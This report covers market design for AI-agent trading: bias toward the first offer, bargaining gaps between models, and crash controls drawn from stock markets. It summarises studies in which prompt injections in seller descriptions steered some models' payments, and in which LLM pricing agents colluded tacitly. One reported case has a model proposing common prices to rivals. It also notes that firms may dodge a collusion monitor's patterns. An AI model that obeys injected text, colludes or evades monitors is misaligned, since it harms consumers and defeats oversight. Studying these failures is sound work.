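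Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare when the researchers gave them the three best-matching businesses. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, and worse still when the search returned more results. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

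Every model strongly favored the first proposal it received. Agents chose it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third, so the fastest business generally had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The gap was smallest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but the first proposal still won 4.5 times as often as the third.

Once businesses learn that agents take the first of several equally good offers, they gain more from answering faster than from improving their work or cutting their prices, even though taking the first such offer does no harm in itself.

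Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors and prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, although the strongest injection worked on Gemini in the restaurant market. Injections often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the manipulative business. Fake awards and reviews also worked well on the two small models.

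### Whether newer models still do this

Those models are from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the arrival-order test on 2026 models. Related tests suggest that some agents still have the problem.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models, including GPT-5.4, thousands of choices between hotels. Five small models chose the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time, while the other 23 based their choices on the hotels themselves. This is encouraging, but the models saw all their options at once, so they never had to decide whether to wait for a better one. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) still found a strong bias toward the first option among AI shoppers.

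Sellers' agents can be hasty too. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent pursued the buyer with the highest opening bid, $10.50, and never spoke to another who was willing to pay up to $40.11. After further training, the agent spoke to all three buyers before choosing one. Training can reduce the problem, but an operator can't assume that every firm's agent has had that training.

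### How an auction stops the race

Financial exchanges reward speed in a similar way, because most of them process orders one at a time as they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two products that track the same American stock index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved, a fast trader could profit by trading the other product before its price caught up. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit from each hardly changed. Traders were spending more and more on speed to compete for the same profits. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between the two cities by roughly 3 milliseconds.

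The race also makes trading more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a seller offers an hour of computing for $2.00, and then a data center fails and the hour becomes worth $2.50. The seller rushes to cancel its offer while 10 buyers' agents rush to accept it. If all 11 are equally fast, the seller loses 10 times out of 11, and it has to charge all its customers more to cover these losses.

Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matching them all at one price. The ten buyers then have to outbid each other, which pushes the price toward $2.50. Being a millisecond faster helps only if the news arrives in the last millisecond of the interval, which happens about 1% of the time.

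In this small example, each buyer wants one hour of computing and each seller has one hour to sell.

| Rank | Most the buyer will pay | Least the seller will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.60 | $1.50 | Trade |
| 2 | $2.30 | $1.80 | Trade |
| 3 | $2.10 | $2.00 | Trade |
| 4 | $1.70 | $2.40 | No trade |

The program ranks buyers from the highest price down and sellers from the lowest price up, then pairs them by rank until a buyer will not pay what the seller wants. Any price between $2.00 and $2.10 would suit the first three pairs, so the program might choose the midpoint and charge all three buyers $2.05. The order in which offers arrive does not affect the result.

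Budish and colleagues proposed batch auctions to fix stock and futures exchanges, where a tenth of a second is a long time. For language models, hiding agents' offers from each other may be the more useful feature of these auctions, because it leaves no first offer to copy. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in an open market influenced the opening offers of both sides, even though the other side had no need to follow it. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), agents haggling over a camera generally settled on a higher price when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and they settled on a lower price when the buyer opened.

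### Collecting offers for work that isn't standard

A price-only auction would suit the $60 of computing but not the translation, because the cheapest offer might come from the worst translator. The retailer can still collect offers for a fixed time:

1. The retailer's agent publishes the job without its spending limit.

2. Translation agents have 30 minutes to submit sealed offers. They can ask questions, and everyone sees the answers.

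3. Ordinary code removes offers that miss a fixed requirement, such as the deadline, and shortens the list to five using price and past results.

4. The retailer's agent receives all five at once, in random order, and chooses one.

The list is short because too many options led to worse choices in the Magentic Marketplace, and the random order stops sellers from paying for the top position. The operator could also check whether a different order changes the result, as with the AI adjudicator. Bansal and colleagues did not test a procedure like this. The procedure would stop sellers from gaining by replying first, but the agent could still choose badly among the five.

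A half-hour wait is acceptable for a job due on Friday, but it grows to an hour and a half if the translation agent then spends half an hour choosing a computing provider and that provider does the same for its own supplier. A good translator with only one free slot may also refuse to hold it open while waiting for an answer. The operator should therefore set the interval according to the job, and use posted prices for purchases that take seconds.

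### When one side has the better agent

Even when timing is fair, one agent may bargain better than another. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents sell their belongings and buy from colleagues with a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and after that nobody could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

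Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which the deals didn't count. In two of the four markets, including the real one, all agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, about 13% and 12% of the $20.05 average price. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

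People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. These people had seen the outcomes of all four markets. The retailer would see only the one price its agent agreed to, so it would have even less reason to suspect anything.

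Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. A firm probably can't make up for a weak model with tougher instructions.

This market shows that customer satisfaction is a poor test of whether an agent got a good price. But it was a friendly market among colleagues, with models from a single developer, so we can't infer from it how large the gap would be on a $400 job between firms.

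### What agents owe the people they represent

An operator could require firms to disclose which model their agents use, but trading partners could exploit that information. If the translation agent learns that the retailer has a weak agent, it may hold out for a higher price. The operator should instead privately show each firm how its prices and results compare with those of other firms that bought similar work.

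The comparison has to include quality. In Kireyev's test, the average price of the hotels that models booked ranged from $247 to $393 a night on identical tasks. Some of the models that booked more expensive hotels were giving more weight to quality, which may be what a customer wants. A retailer that sees only the prices could mistake an agent that chooses for quality for one that negotiates badly.

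Trading rules also need to address agents' loyalty. A human agent generally has a legal duty to act in the principal's interest and not to take secret payments from the other side. If the law treats an AI agent as a tool, the agent can't owe that duty, so the company that supplies the agent would have to owe it instead. Meta's planned fee on sales through Muse creates a potential conflict of interest. A market operator could make suppliers disclose such fees and ban any that depend on which seller the agent picks.

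Trading rules should also stop one agent from representing both sides of a deal. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models conflicting instructions from two people with equal authority, such as a buyer and a seller. Even when a model did not simply side with the buyer, its counteroffer could favor the buyer. A seller who shared an agent with the buyer could lose money without knowing why.

Finally, an operator could set a minimum standard for how well agents represent their users. Before admitting an agent, the operator would test it in practice negotiations where the operator knows the best available price. The operator could also measure how easily sales talk sways the agent. *A Cue's Hidden Price* does this by finding how much more an agent will pay because of a marketing cue. If a "bestseller" label makes the retailer's agent choose a $430 offer over an equally good one at $400, the label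 is worth at least $30 to the seller.

An agent that fails could still buy through posted prices or auctions, where bargaining skill matters less. In the computing auction, the buyer who was willing to pay $2.60 could say so and still pay only $2.05. A clever agent can gain a little by bidding below its true limit when there are few bidders, but hardly anything in a large market. Auctions therefore protect people with weaker agents and remove the reward for speed.

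Publishing recent prices would help weak negotiators too. Unfortunately, it can also help sellers keep prices high.

### How sellers can collude without talking

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to supply. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the others' prices, all four charge about $1.33 and each earns 8 cents per potential customer in each period. If all four charge $2.05, each earns 20 cents.

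A firm could earn 34 cents, 14 cents more than before, by cutting its price to $1.50 for one period while the others stayed at $2.05. But if the others respond by going back to $1.33, and it has to follow, it earns 12 cents less in every later period. After two such periods it has lost more than it gained. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms leave their prices alone because they expect this response, even if they have never discussed prices.

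Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs could learn to collude by trial and error. The programs kept prices high and punished price cuts, although nobody had told them to. But they needed a lot of training, which made it doubtful that firms would use them.

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximize long-run profit, and prices quickly rose above the competitive level. When the prompt repeated the importance of profit, the agents earned nearly as much as a monopolist. When the prompt included a reminder that lower prices usually sell more, the agents charged less, but still more than the competitive price. They also replaced some agents' plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and those agents then charged more. An August 2026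 update found that the results hold with GPT-5.2.

### What makes collusion harder

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for conditions that would break up collusion among AI agents, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | How far prices exceeded the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that care about long-run profit | 22% |
| One that cares about long-run profit, one that doesn't | 10% |
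| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Two running on models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three that care about long-run profit | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

This suggests that a market with five or more sellers is fairly safe, but Lee's results make that doubtful. In Lee's four-firm markets, firms captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion when they all used Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 24% with DeepSeek's cheapest model. Firms using GPT-5 nano gained nothing, but only because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers. Customers in those markets were worse off than they would have been under successful collusion.

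Mixing models doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. In a market with one firm on each model, the firms captured 2% of the extra profit, but two Gemini firms and two Claude firms together captured 92%, more than either model achieved alone. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models could behave differently.

The way a firm sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay competitive. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high when they saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price every period. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and changed their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods moved toward competitive prices. An operator that inspects only the model and the prompt would miss this difference.

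In all these simulations, the same few sellers met repeatedly and sold nearly the same product. The market for computing is similar. Translation jobs vary and many firms can do them, so collusion should be harder in translation.

### Why fines worked and a ban didn't

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an operator can stop collusion while it is happening. Two firms each produced two goods, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply. They could collude by dividing the market, each leaving one good mostly to the other.

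The researchers compared a market without rules, a market where the prompt forbade collusion, and a market with a "governance graph". The graph publicly lists each status a firm can have (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the rules for moving between them. An ordinary program watched for suspicious patterns, such as one firm dominating each good, and another imposed the penalties. Fines rose from 35% of a round's profit to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200.

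| Result over 90 runs each | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The ban barely helped, and GPT-5 Mini's average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under it. The governance graph lowered the score for all six combinations of models.

The ban carried no penalty. Fines that are large enough, given the chance of being caught, deter collusion just as the risk of losing a deposit deters cheating on a job.

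These results probably overstate how well the method works. The program punished firms for much the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so the firms may have learned to avoid those patterns rather than to compete. The program also penalized someone in 81 of the 90 runs, and it is hard to know how often it would fine honest firms. A translation firm that handles only French because it employs French editors could look as if it had agreed to leave German to a competitor. An operator should therefore investigate such patterns before fining anyone.

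### What competition law can reach

Competition law in the United States and the European Union generally prohibits price-fixing agreements and some other forms of coordination between firms, but it allows a firm to notice its competitors' prices and decide not to undercut them. Two firms whose agents independently learn to keep prices high may therefore have broken no law. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" partly because of its legal meaning.

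Antitrust law applies more readily to collusion when agents communicate with each other. In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) quotes the model's later remark that its "pricing coordination worked". If agents can make contracts for their principals, courts could plausibly treat such an exchange as a price-fixing agreement between the firms. An operator should keep these messages or prevent competing sellers from sending them.

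Authorities can also target shared information, as the US Justice Department did in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues believe their result on unequal data supports this approach.

Blaming their software is unlikely to protect firms. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But he was describing what prosecutors expect of a firm's compliance program, and they would still need to show an agreement.

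A law that punished whichever firm raised prices could punish the wrong one. When Lee had firms run by different models compete, the Gemini firms set the highest prices but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek firms, which charged slightly less and took their customers. Some authorities can act without finding a guilty firm. After investigating a market, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can order changes to how the market works even if nobody has broken the law.

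An operator can do the same through its membership rules. It could show buyers every current offer but give sellers only a delayed average, so that they can't quickly detect and punish a price cut. It would also have to stop sellers from posing as buyers to see current offers. Sealed auctions help, but they aren't enough on their own, since Fish and colleagues found similar behavior in auctions. An operator that takes a percentage of each sale earns more when prices are high, so an outside auditor should check how well it enforces its own rules.

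## Learn from crashes in automated markets

Market rules that work on ordinary days can still fail in one afternoon, because automated traders react to each other faster than people can follow. Markets among AI agents are too new and small to offer much evidence about such failures, but stock and futures markets have been automated for far longer, and regulators have reconstructed some of their failures almost second by second.

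### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

A flash crash is a very fast fall in prices that largely reverses soon after and is caused by how orders interact, not by news. The best-known one began at 2:32 p.m. New York time on May 6, 2010, when an investment firm started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and selling it is a quick way to protect a portfolio against falling stock prices. Reuters named the fund manager Waddell & Reed as the seller. The firm would not confirm this but said it had sold E-minis that day because it was worried about Europe's debt crisis, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

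A joint report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found that a program had done the selling. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however fast it had to sell. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report at length.

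A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume treats heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000 in a minute, it sells 4,500, although no new buyer has arrived.

Meanwhile, the offers to buy were disappearing, as SEC official Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, described.

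| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Morning | Offers to buy E-minis add up to about 100,000 contracts |
| 2:32 p.m. | The sale begins, with fewer than 50,000 contracts of such offers left |
| 2:40 | About 15,000 are left, and prices start to plunge |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders buy and sell over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more |
| 2:45:28 | About 1,000 contracts of offers are left, and the futures exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
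| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and futures prices steady and then rise |
| 2:51 | The program finishes its sale |
| 3:08 | Futures are almost back to where they started |

Offers to buy near the current price had stayed steady for most of the day, so the market looked healthy to anyone who watched only those. But the offers at lower prices, which a large sale would need, had disappeared.

The firms that normally buy from sellers and resell to buyers could not absorb the order. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts during the four days studied, or 8% of what the seller wanted to sell. Just before the pause, the fastest of these firms sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, so they competed with the seller for the remaining buyers.

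Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching stocks, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many firms there stopped trading. Some had reached their own limits on losses, and others couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. Berman notes that the firms' pauses began at different times. Procter & Gamble's stock was down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next, because nobody put up the roughly $25 million needed to buy the shares on sale. It then rose by more than 25% in five minutes. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in the stock at 2:45:52, but according to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, orders then went to other venues and the price kept falling.

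Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, some at a penny or less. The exchanges later canceled these trades. Anyone who had sold Procter & Gamble at its low got no relief, because its price had fallen by less than 60%.

### Why people still disagree about the cause

The official report's explanation starts with the large order. One objection to this explanation is that the program sold only about 35,000 of its contracts while prices were falling and the rest while they were recovering. Berman answers that the order did its damage indirectly, by changing how other programs traded, and that this effect took a few minutes to spread. His answer is plausible but hard to test on a single crash. There is also a dispute about how aggressively the program sold. The data company Nanex argues that the program never accepted existing offers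 to buy and only posted its own offers to sell, whereas Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half its orders were market orders, which trade at whatever price is available.

Kirilenko and colleagues asked whether fast traders had behaved differently in the crash. They measured how these traders' holdings moved with prices, second by second, and found the same pattern while prices fell as on the three days before. The pattern did change for slower market makers. The finding indicates that fast traders did not panic, but they could still have made the fall worse. Selling contracts within seconds of buying them deepens a fall when there are few buyers, though it does little harm when there are many. The study is also not an independent check on the official report, because the report drew partly on an early version of the study.

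In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) attribute the crash to a broken link between markets. When E-minis become cheaper than a fund that tracks the same index, traders normally buy one and sell the other until the gap closes. They find suggestive evidence that this trading broke down, which left the seller dependent on the buyers in one market. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge), one of the two researchers argues that markets should monitor such links for early signs of a crash, as earthquake alarms detect the first, weaker waves.

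In 2015 the US Justice Department charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with contributing to the crash by spoofing. Spoofing means placing large orders that one intends to cancel, to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the next year. But he had used the same technique on many other days without causing a crash, so his orders can't fully explain this one.

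All of these accounts could be partly true. Most of them involve no lawbreaking or faulty software, which should worry market designers.

### How Knight Capital turned 212 orders into 4 million trades

Knight Capital was a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks. On August 1, 2012, a fault in one of its programs turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight accidentally bought $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold $3.15 billion of others, and lost over $460 million on them.

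The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault in Knight's trading program back nine years. The program split large orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function, Power Peg, with a counter that stopped it once an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, and in 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the software on one of the eight servers, and on that server the switch started Power Peg, which could no longer stop when an order was complete.

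| Stage | What went wrong | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter and didn't retest Power Peg | A rule to test or delete unused code |
| Installation | One server kept the old code | A check by a second person |
| 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | Staff received 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, and nobody acted on them | Alerts that somebody has to answer |
| Sending orders | Millions of orders went out for the 212 that came in | An automatic comparison of the two |
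| Growing holdings | The unwanted stocks piled up in an account with a $2 million limit | A limit that actually blocks new orders |
| Response | Staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, so those failed too | Clear instructions on when to disconnect |

Several of these controls could each have prevented the loss or made it much smaller. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks used leftover test data to quote prices. It fixed that system without considering whether its other programs could also send bad orders.

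The incident also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets (SEC, 2013).

### How Citigroup entered $58 million as $444 billion

Citigroup had many of the safeguards that Knight lacked, and a person was there to approve the order. On May 2, 2022, a trader in its London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

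The trader did check the total. But a price feed was down, and the software had filled in a price of −1, so the field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden, all at once. Fixed limits on individual stocks stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last box that gave the remaining total as about $196 billion.

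The trader canceled the order 14 minutes after placing it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, and a broad index of European stocks had dropped by just over 4%. The firm lost $48 million, and two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. The damage could have been far worse, but automatic controls suspended many of the orders, and the program was spreading its sales over the whole day, which gave the trader time to notice.

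A limit that Citigroup's New York desk had used since 2013 would have prevented all of this. It capped the total value of such orders, but nobody had set it up in London. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by 5%. Citigroup raised that threshold to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and did not review it until after the accident. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the second regulator, adds that Citigroup had tested its systems one by one but never followed an order through all of them.

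The people who were supposed to monitor trading didn't help. The usual team was on leave. The desk covering for it had 284 alerts on its system about very large orders, but was phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an e-mail about the problem 20 minutes after the trader canceled the order.

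A retailer that asks an employee to approve everything its agents buy could easily give that employee a screen like the one with 711 warnings.

### How forced sales fed themselves in October 2025

On October 10, 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, and cryptocurrency prices fell steeply. Many traders had bought with borrowed money. When the value of a borrower's coins falls close to the amount of the loan, the exchange automatically sells the coins to protect the lender. The data service CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion in positions that exchanges forcibly closed within a day.

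These sales can trigger one another. Suppose a coin costs $100, and three groups of borrowers have loans that force a sale at $95, $90 and $85. Each forced sale lowers the price by $5. If bad news lowers the price to $95, the first group's coins are sold and the price falls to $90. That triggers the second group's sale, which lowers the price to $85 and triggers the third, leaving it at $80. The news accounts for $5 of the fall and the forced sales for $15. If there were enough buyers to limit the effect of each sale to $4, the price would stop at $91 and only the first group would have to sell.

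Some exchanges also made things harder for careful traders. When a borrower's losses exceed what the exchange can cover, the exchange may close the winning side of the bet as well. A trader who made two opposite bets for safety could lose the profitable one and be left with only the losing one.

### What these failures have in common

In the crashes of 2010 and 2025, one program's sale raised the volume or lowered the price, which triggered another program's rule to sell. Buyers also withdrew in 2010. Each had a good reason, since a firm that can't tell whether a price is real should probably not trade on it, but if most firms withdraw in the same minute, hardly anyone is left to buy.

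Unlike the 2010 crash, the Knight and Citigroup incidents each came entirely from one firm's bad orders and needed no chain reaction. In all three, trading was much faster than the people who might have stopped it. Knight's staff needed 45 minutes to stop the orders and made the fault worse while they looked for it. In 2010, an automatic five-second pause in the futures market came just before that market recovered, but it did not help the stocks that were still falling.

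### Whether AI agents would do the same

An AI agent could repeat Knight's mistake. Suppose the translation agent buys computing in $1 blocks but never receives the confirmations. It might conclude that each purchase failed and try again. At one attempt a second, it would spend $2,700 in 45 minutes on a job that needs $60. A mandate with a firm ceiling on total spending, the kind of limit Knight didn't have, prevents this.

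Chain reactions depend on how similarly agents behave. Independent errors mostly cancel out across a thousand agents, while errors from one shared model don't. Many markets will probably fall between these extremes, for example because agents on different models share a bias toward certain marketplaces, a possibility that Hadfield and Koh raise. A standard formula shows how little similarity it takes to do harm. If n agents make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, the typical error of their average, as a share of one agent's error, is

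√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

| Correlation between two agents' errors | Error of the average of 1,000 agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% of a single agent's error |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 1 | 100% |

With a thousand agents, even a weak correlation of 0.1 between their errors makes the market's error ten times as large as it would be if the agents were independent. Mixing models only partly solves this. If the agents are split equally among five models, and all agents on one model make the same error, the error in their average is still 45% as large as a single agent's error.

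The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that firms' reliance on the same models and suppliers could make their trading more alike. The Bank of England made a similar point in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), and added that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to cause it. Neither report measures how likely these outcomes are.

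The experimental evidence is more reassuring about one kind of herding, in which traders copy each other. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), published through the US Federal Reserve, the economists Hansen and Lee had language models repeat classic experiments in which traders see both a private hint about an asset's value and earlier traders' decisions. The models relied mostly on their own hints and followed the crowd less than people do. But they could be induced to follow it when their instructions guided them toward maximizing profit, and firms are likely to give their trading agents such instructions. The experiments also provide little evidence about the risk of many agents sharing a model. Agents that ignore each other will still sell at the same time if they all interpret the same news in the same way.

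Agents might also copy each other's bad conduct, much as one cooperative agent made others more cooperative in the experiment by Hsing and colleagues. Suppose a careless evaluator pays one translation agent $400 for nonsense. If other agents find out and start delivering nonsense too, the market could soon have hundreds of such deliveries. An operator could reduce this risk by keeping sellers from seeing each other's deliveries.

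### Where the comparison with exchanges fails

A fall in prices can cause further falls only if many people hold the same thing and can sell it. Most markets for custom work don't meet this condition. A retailer that buys 50 French pages about its products can't sell them in a panic, because nobody else wants them, and there is no common price to trigger other agents' rules. The market for computing is closer to a financial market, particularly if agents trade contracts for future hours.

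In markets without resale, a chain reaction is more likely to show up as a shortage. For example, four computing suppliers might each be running 80 jobs, with room for 100. One fails, and its customers' agents immediately move to the other three. Each now has almost 107 jobs and may fail too. The three could have coped if every supplier had been running 75 jobs or fewer, because they would then have had at most 100 each.

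Cleaning up after a crash would also be harder in agent markets. Exchanges could cancel the absurd trades of 2010 because shares can go back to their sellers. An operator can refund $400, but it can't return the translator's work or take back a confidential text that a computing agent has already read. Working out what happened could also take longer when agents trade across dozens of platforms. In 2010, the CFTC needed a few weeks to assemble the futures data, which came from a single exchange, while the SEC needed about three months for the stock data because every exchange kept its records differently.

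## Install limits, pauses and kill switches

An agent market can undo very little after a crash, so most of its protection has to work before or during trades. Stock exchanges have been building such controls since the crash of October 1987, and agent markets can copy many of them.

### The controls in the order they act

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses or slows a whole market when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A kill switch stops one participant and cancels its open offers. Both act after something has gone wrong, while simpler controls can act earlier.

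| Control | What it does in the translation market | Who should hold it | How fast it must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before an offer goes out | Blocks a $4,000 offer under a $400 mandate, or the same order sent twice | The retailer's payment software, with the operator as a second check | Milliseconds, on every offer |
| Spending and rate limits | Stop an agent that keeps buying the same $1 block of computing | The principal for its own agents, the operator for each firm | Before the next deal |
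| Price bands | Reject offers far from recent prices | The operator | Before the offer reaches anyone |
| Market-wide pause | Stops new deals for everyone | The operator, through an automatic rule | Seconds |
| Kill switch | Stops one firm's agents | The firm, its software supplier and the operator, each separately | About a second after the decision |
| Cancellation afterward | Undoes trades at absurd prices | The operator, under published rules | Minutes to announce, hours to decide |

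Like identity checks, the automatic controls should run in ordinary code. For these controls, a language model would also be too slow. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 academic designs for AI agents that trade in financial markets. None described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model, and one popular design took about four minutes to reach a decision.

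### How much is at risk before anyone reacts

An operator can estimate how much a faulty agent could spend before it stops:

exposure = deals per second × average value of a deal × seconds until the agent stops

An agent that makes 50 deals a second at $20 each puts $1,000 at risk every second. If a monitor catches it after 30 seconds, the total is $30,000. If a person has to read an alert and find the right button, which might take ten minutes, the total is $600,000. An automatic check that works in one second keeps it to $1,000.

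The formula also gives a speed limit for trading. If the operator is willing to risk $5,000 per agent and needs 30 seconds to stop one, it should allow each agent at most eight $20 deals a second. It can instead cap each agent's total spending at $5,000, which makes a slow monitor matter much less.

Not all the exposure will turn into losses, since some purchases may be useful. But the formula covers only one agent. If 200 agents share a faulty model, their combined exposure at 30 seconds is $6 million, so the operator also needs limits for each firm and each model.

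### The American system

American stock markets use controls at several of these stages. The earliest is the market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), which applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange. A broker must have controls designed to reject orders that would take a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must keep the financial limits under its own "direct and exclusive control", and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight Capital broke this rule. The requirement that brokers control the limits suggests that an agent market shouldn't rely only on limits that traders set for themselves.

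The next safeguard, called limit up-limit down, sets price bands for each stock. For a large company's stock that costs more than $3, the bands are 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $25, nobody can trade below $23.75 or above $26.25. When the lowest offer to sell falls to the lower band, or the highest offer to buy rises to the upper one, traders have 15 seconds to accept or cancel the offers at that band. If they don't, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Most smaller companies' stocks have 10% bands, and cheaper stocks have wider ones. The bands for large stocks double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

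The countdown prevents most pauses. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), prices reached a band and started the countdown 97,195 times in 2025, but only 10,763 pauses followed, about 43 per trading day.

Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors.

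| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | All trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | All trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

Some American exchanges are preparing to trade almost around the clock. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved separate price bands for the night, which the exchanges expected to introduce on December 6, 2026. Most will be 20% wide, measured from the day's closing price and a price from early evening. Reaching a band at night won't pause trading automatically. But if an exchange halts a stock, it stays closed for the rest of the night session, because more buyers and sellers are around in the morning.

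Exchanges can also cancel trades after they happen. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Rule Change to Extend Trading* reports that Nasdaq's rules on clearly erroneous trades will also apply at night.

### The European system

The European Union regulates traders as well as exchanges. Firms that trade by algorithm must check orders before sending them and have a kill function that can cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. According to the law firm Shearman, national regulators must require exchanges to be able to halt or limit trading after a sharp price move and, in exceptional cases, to cancel or change trades.

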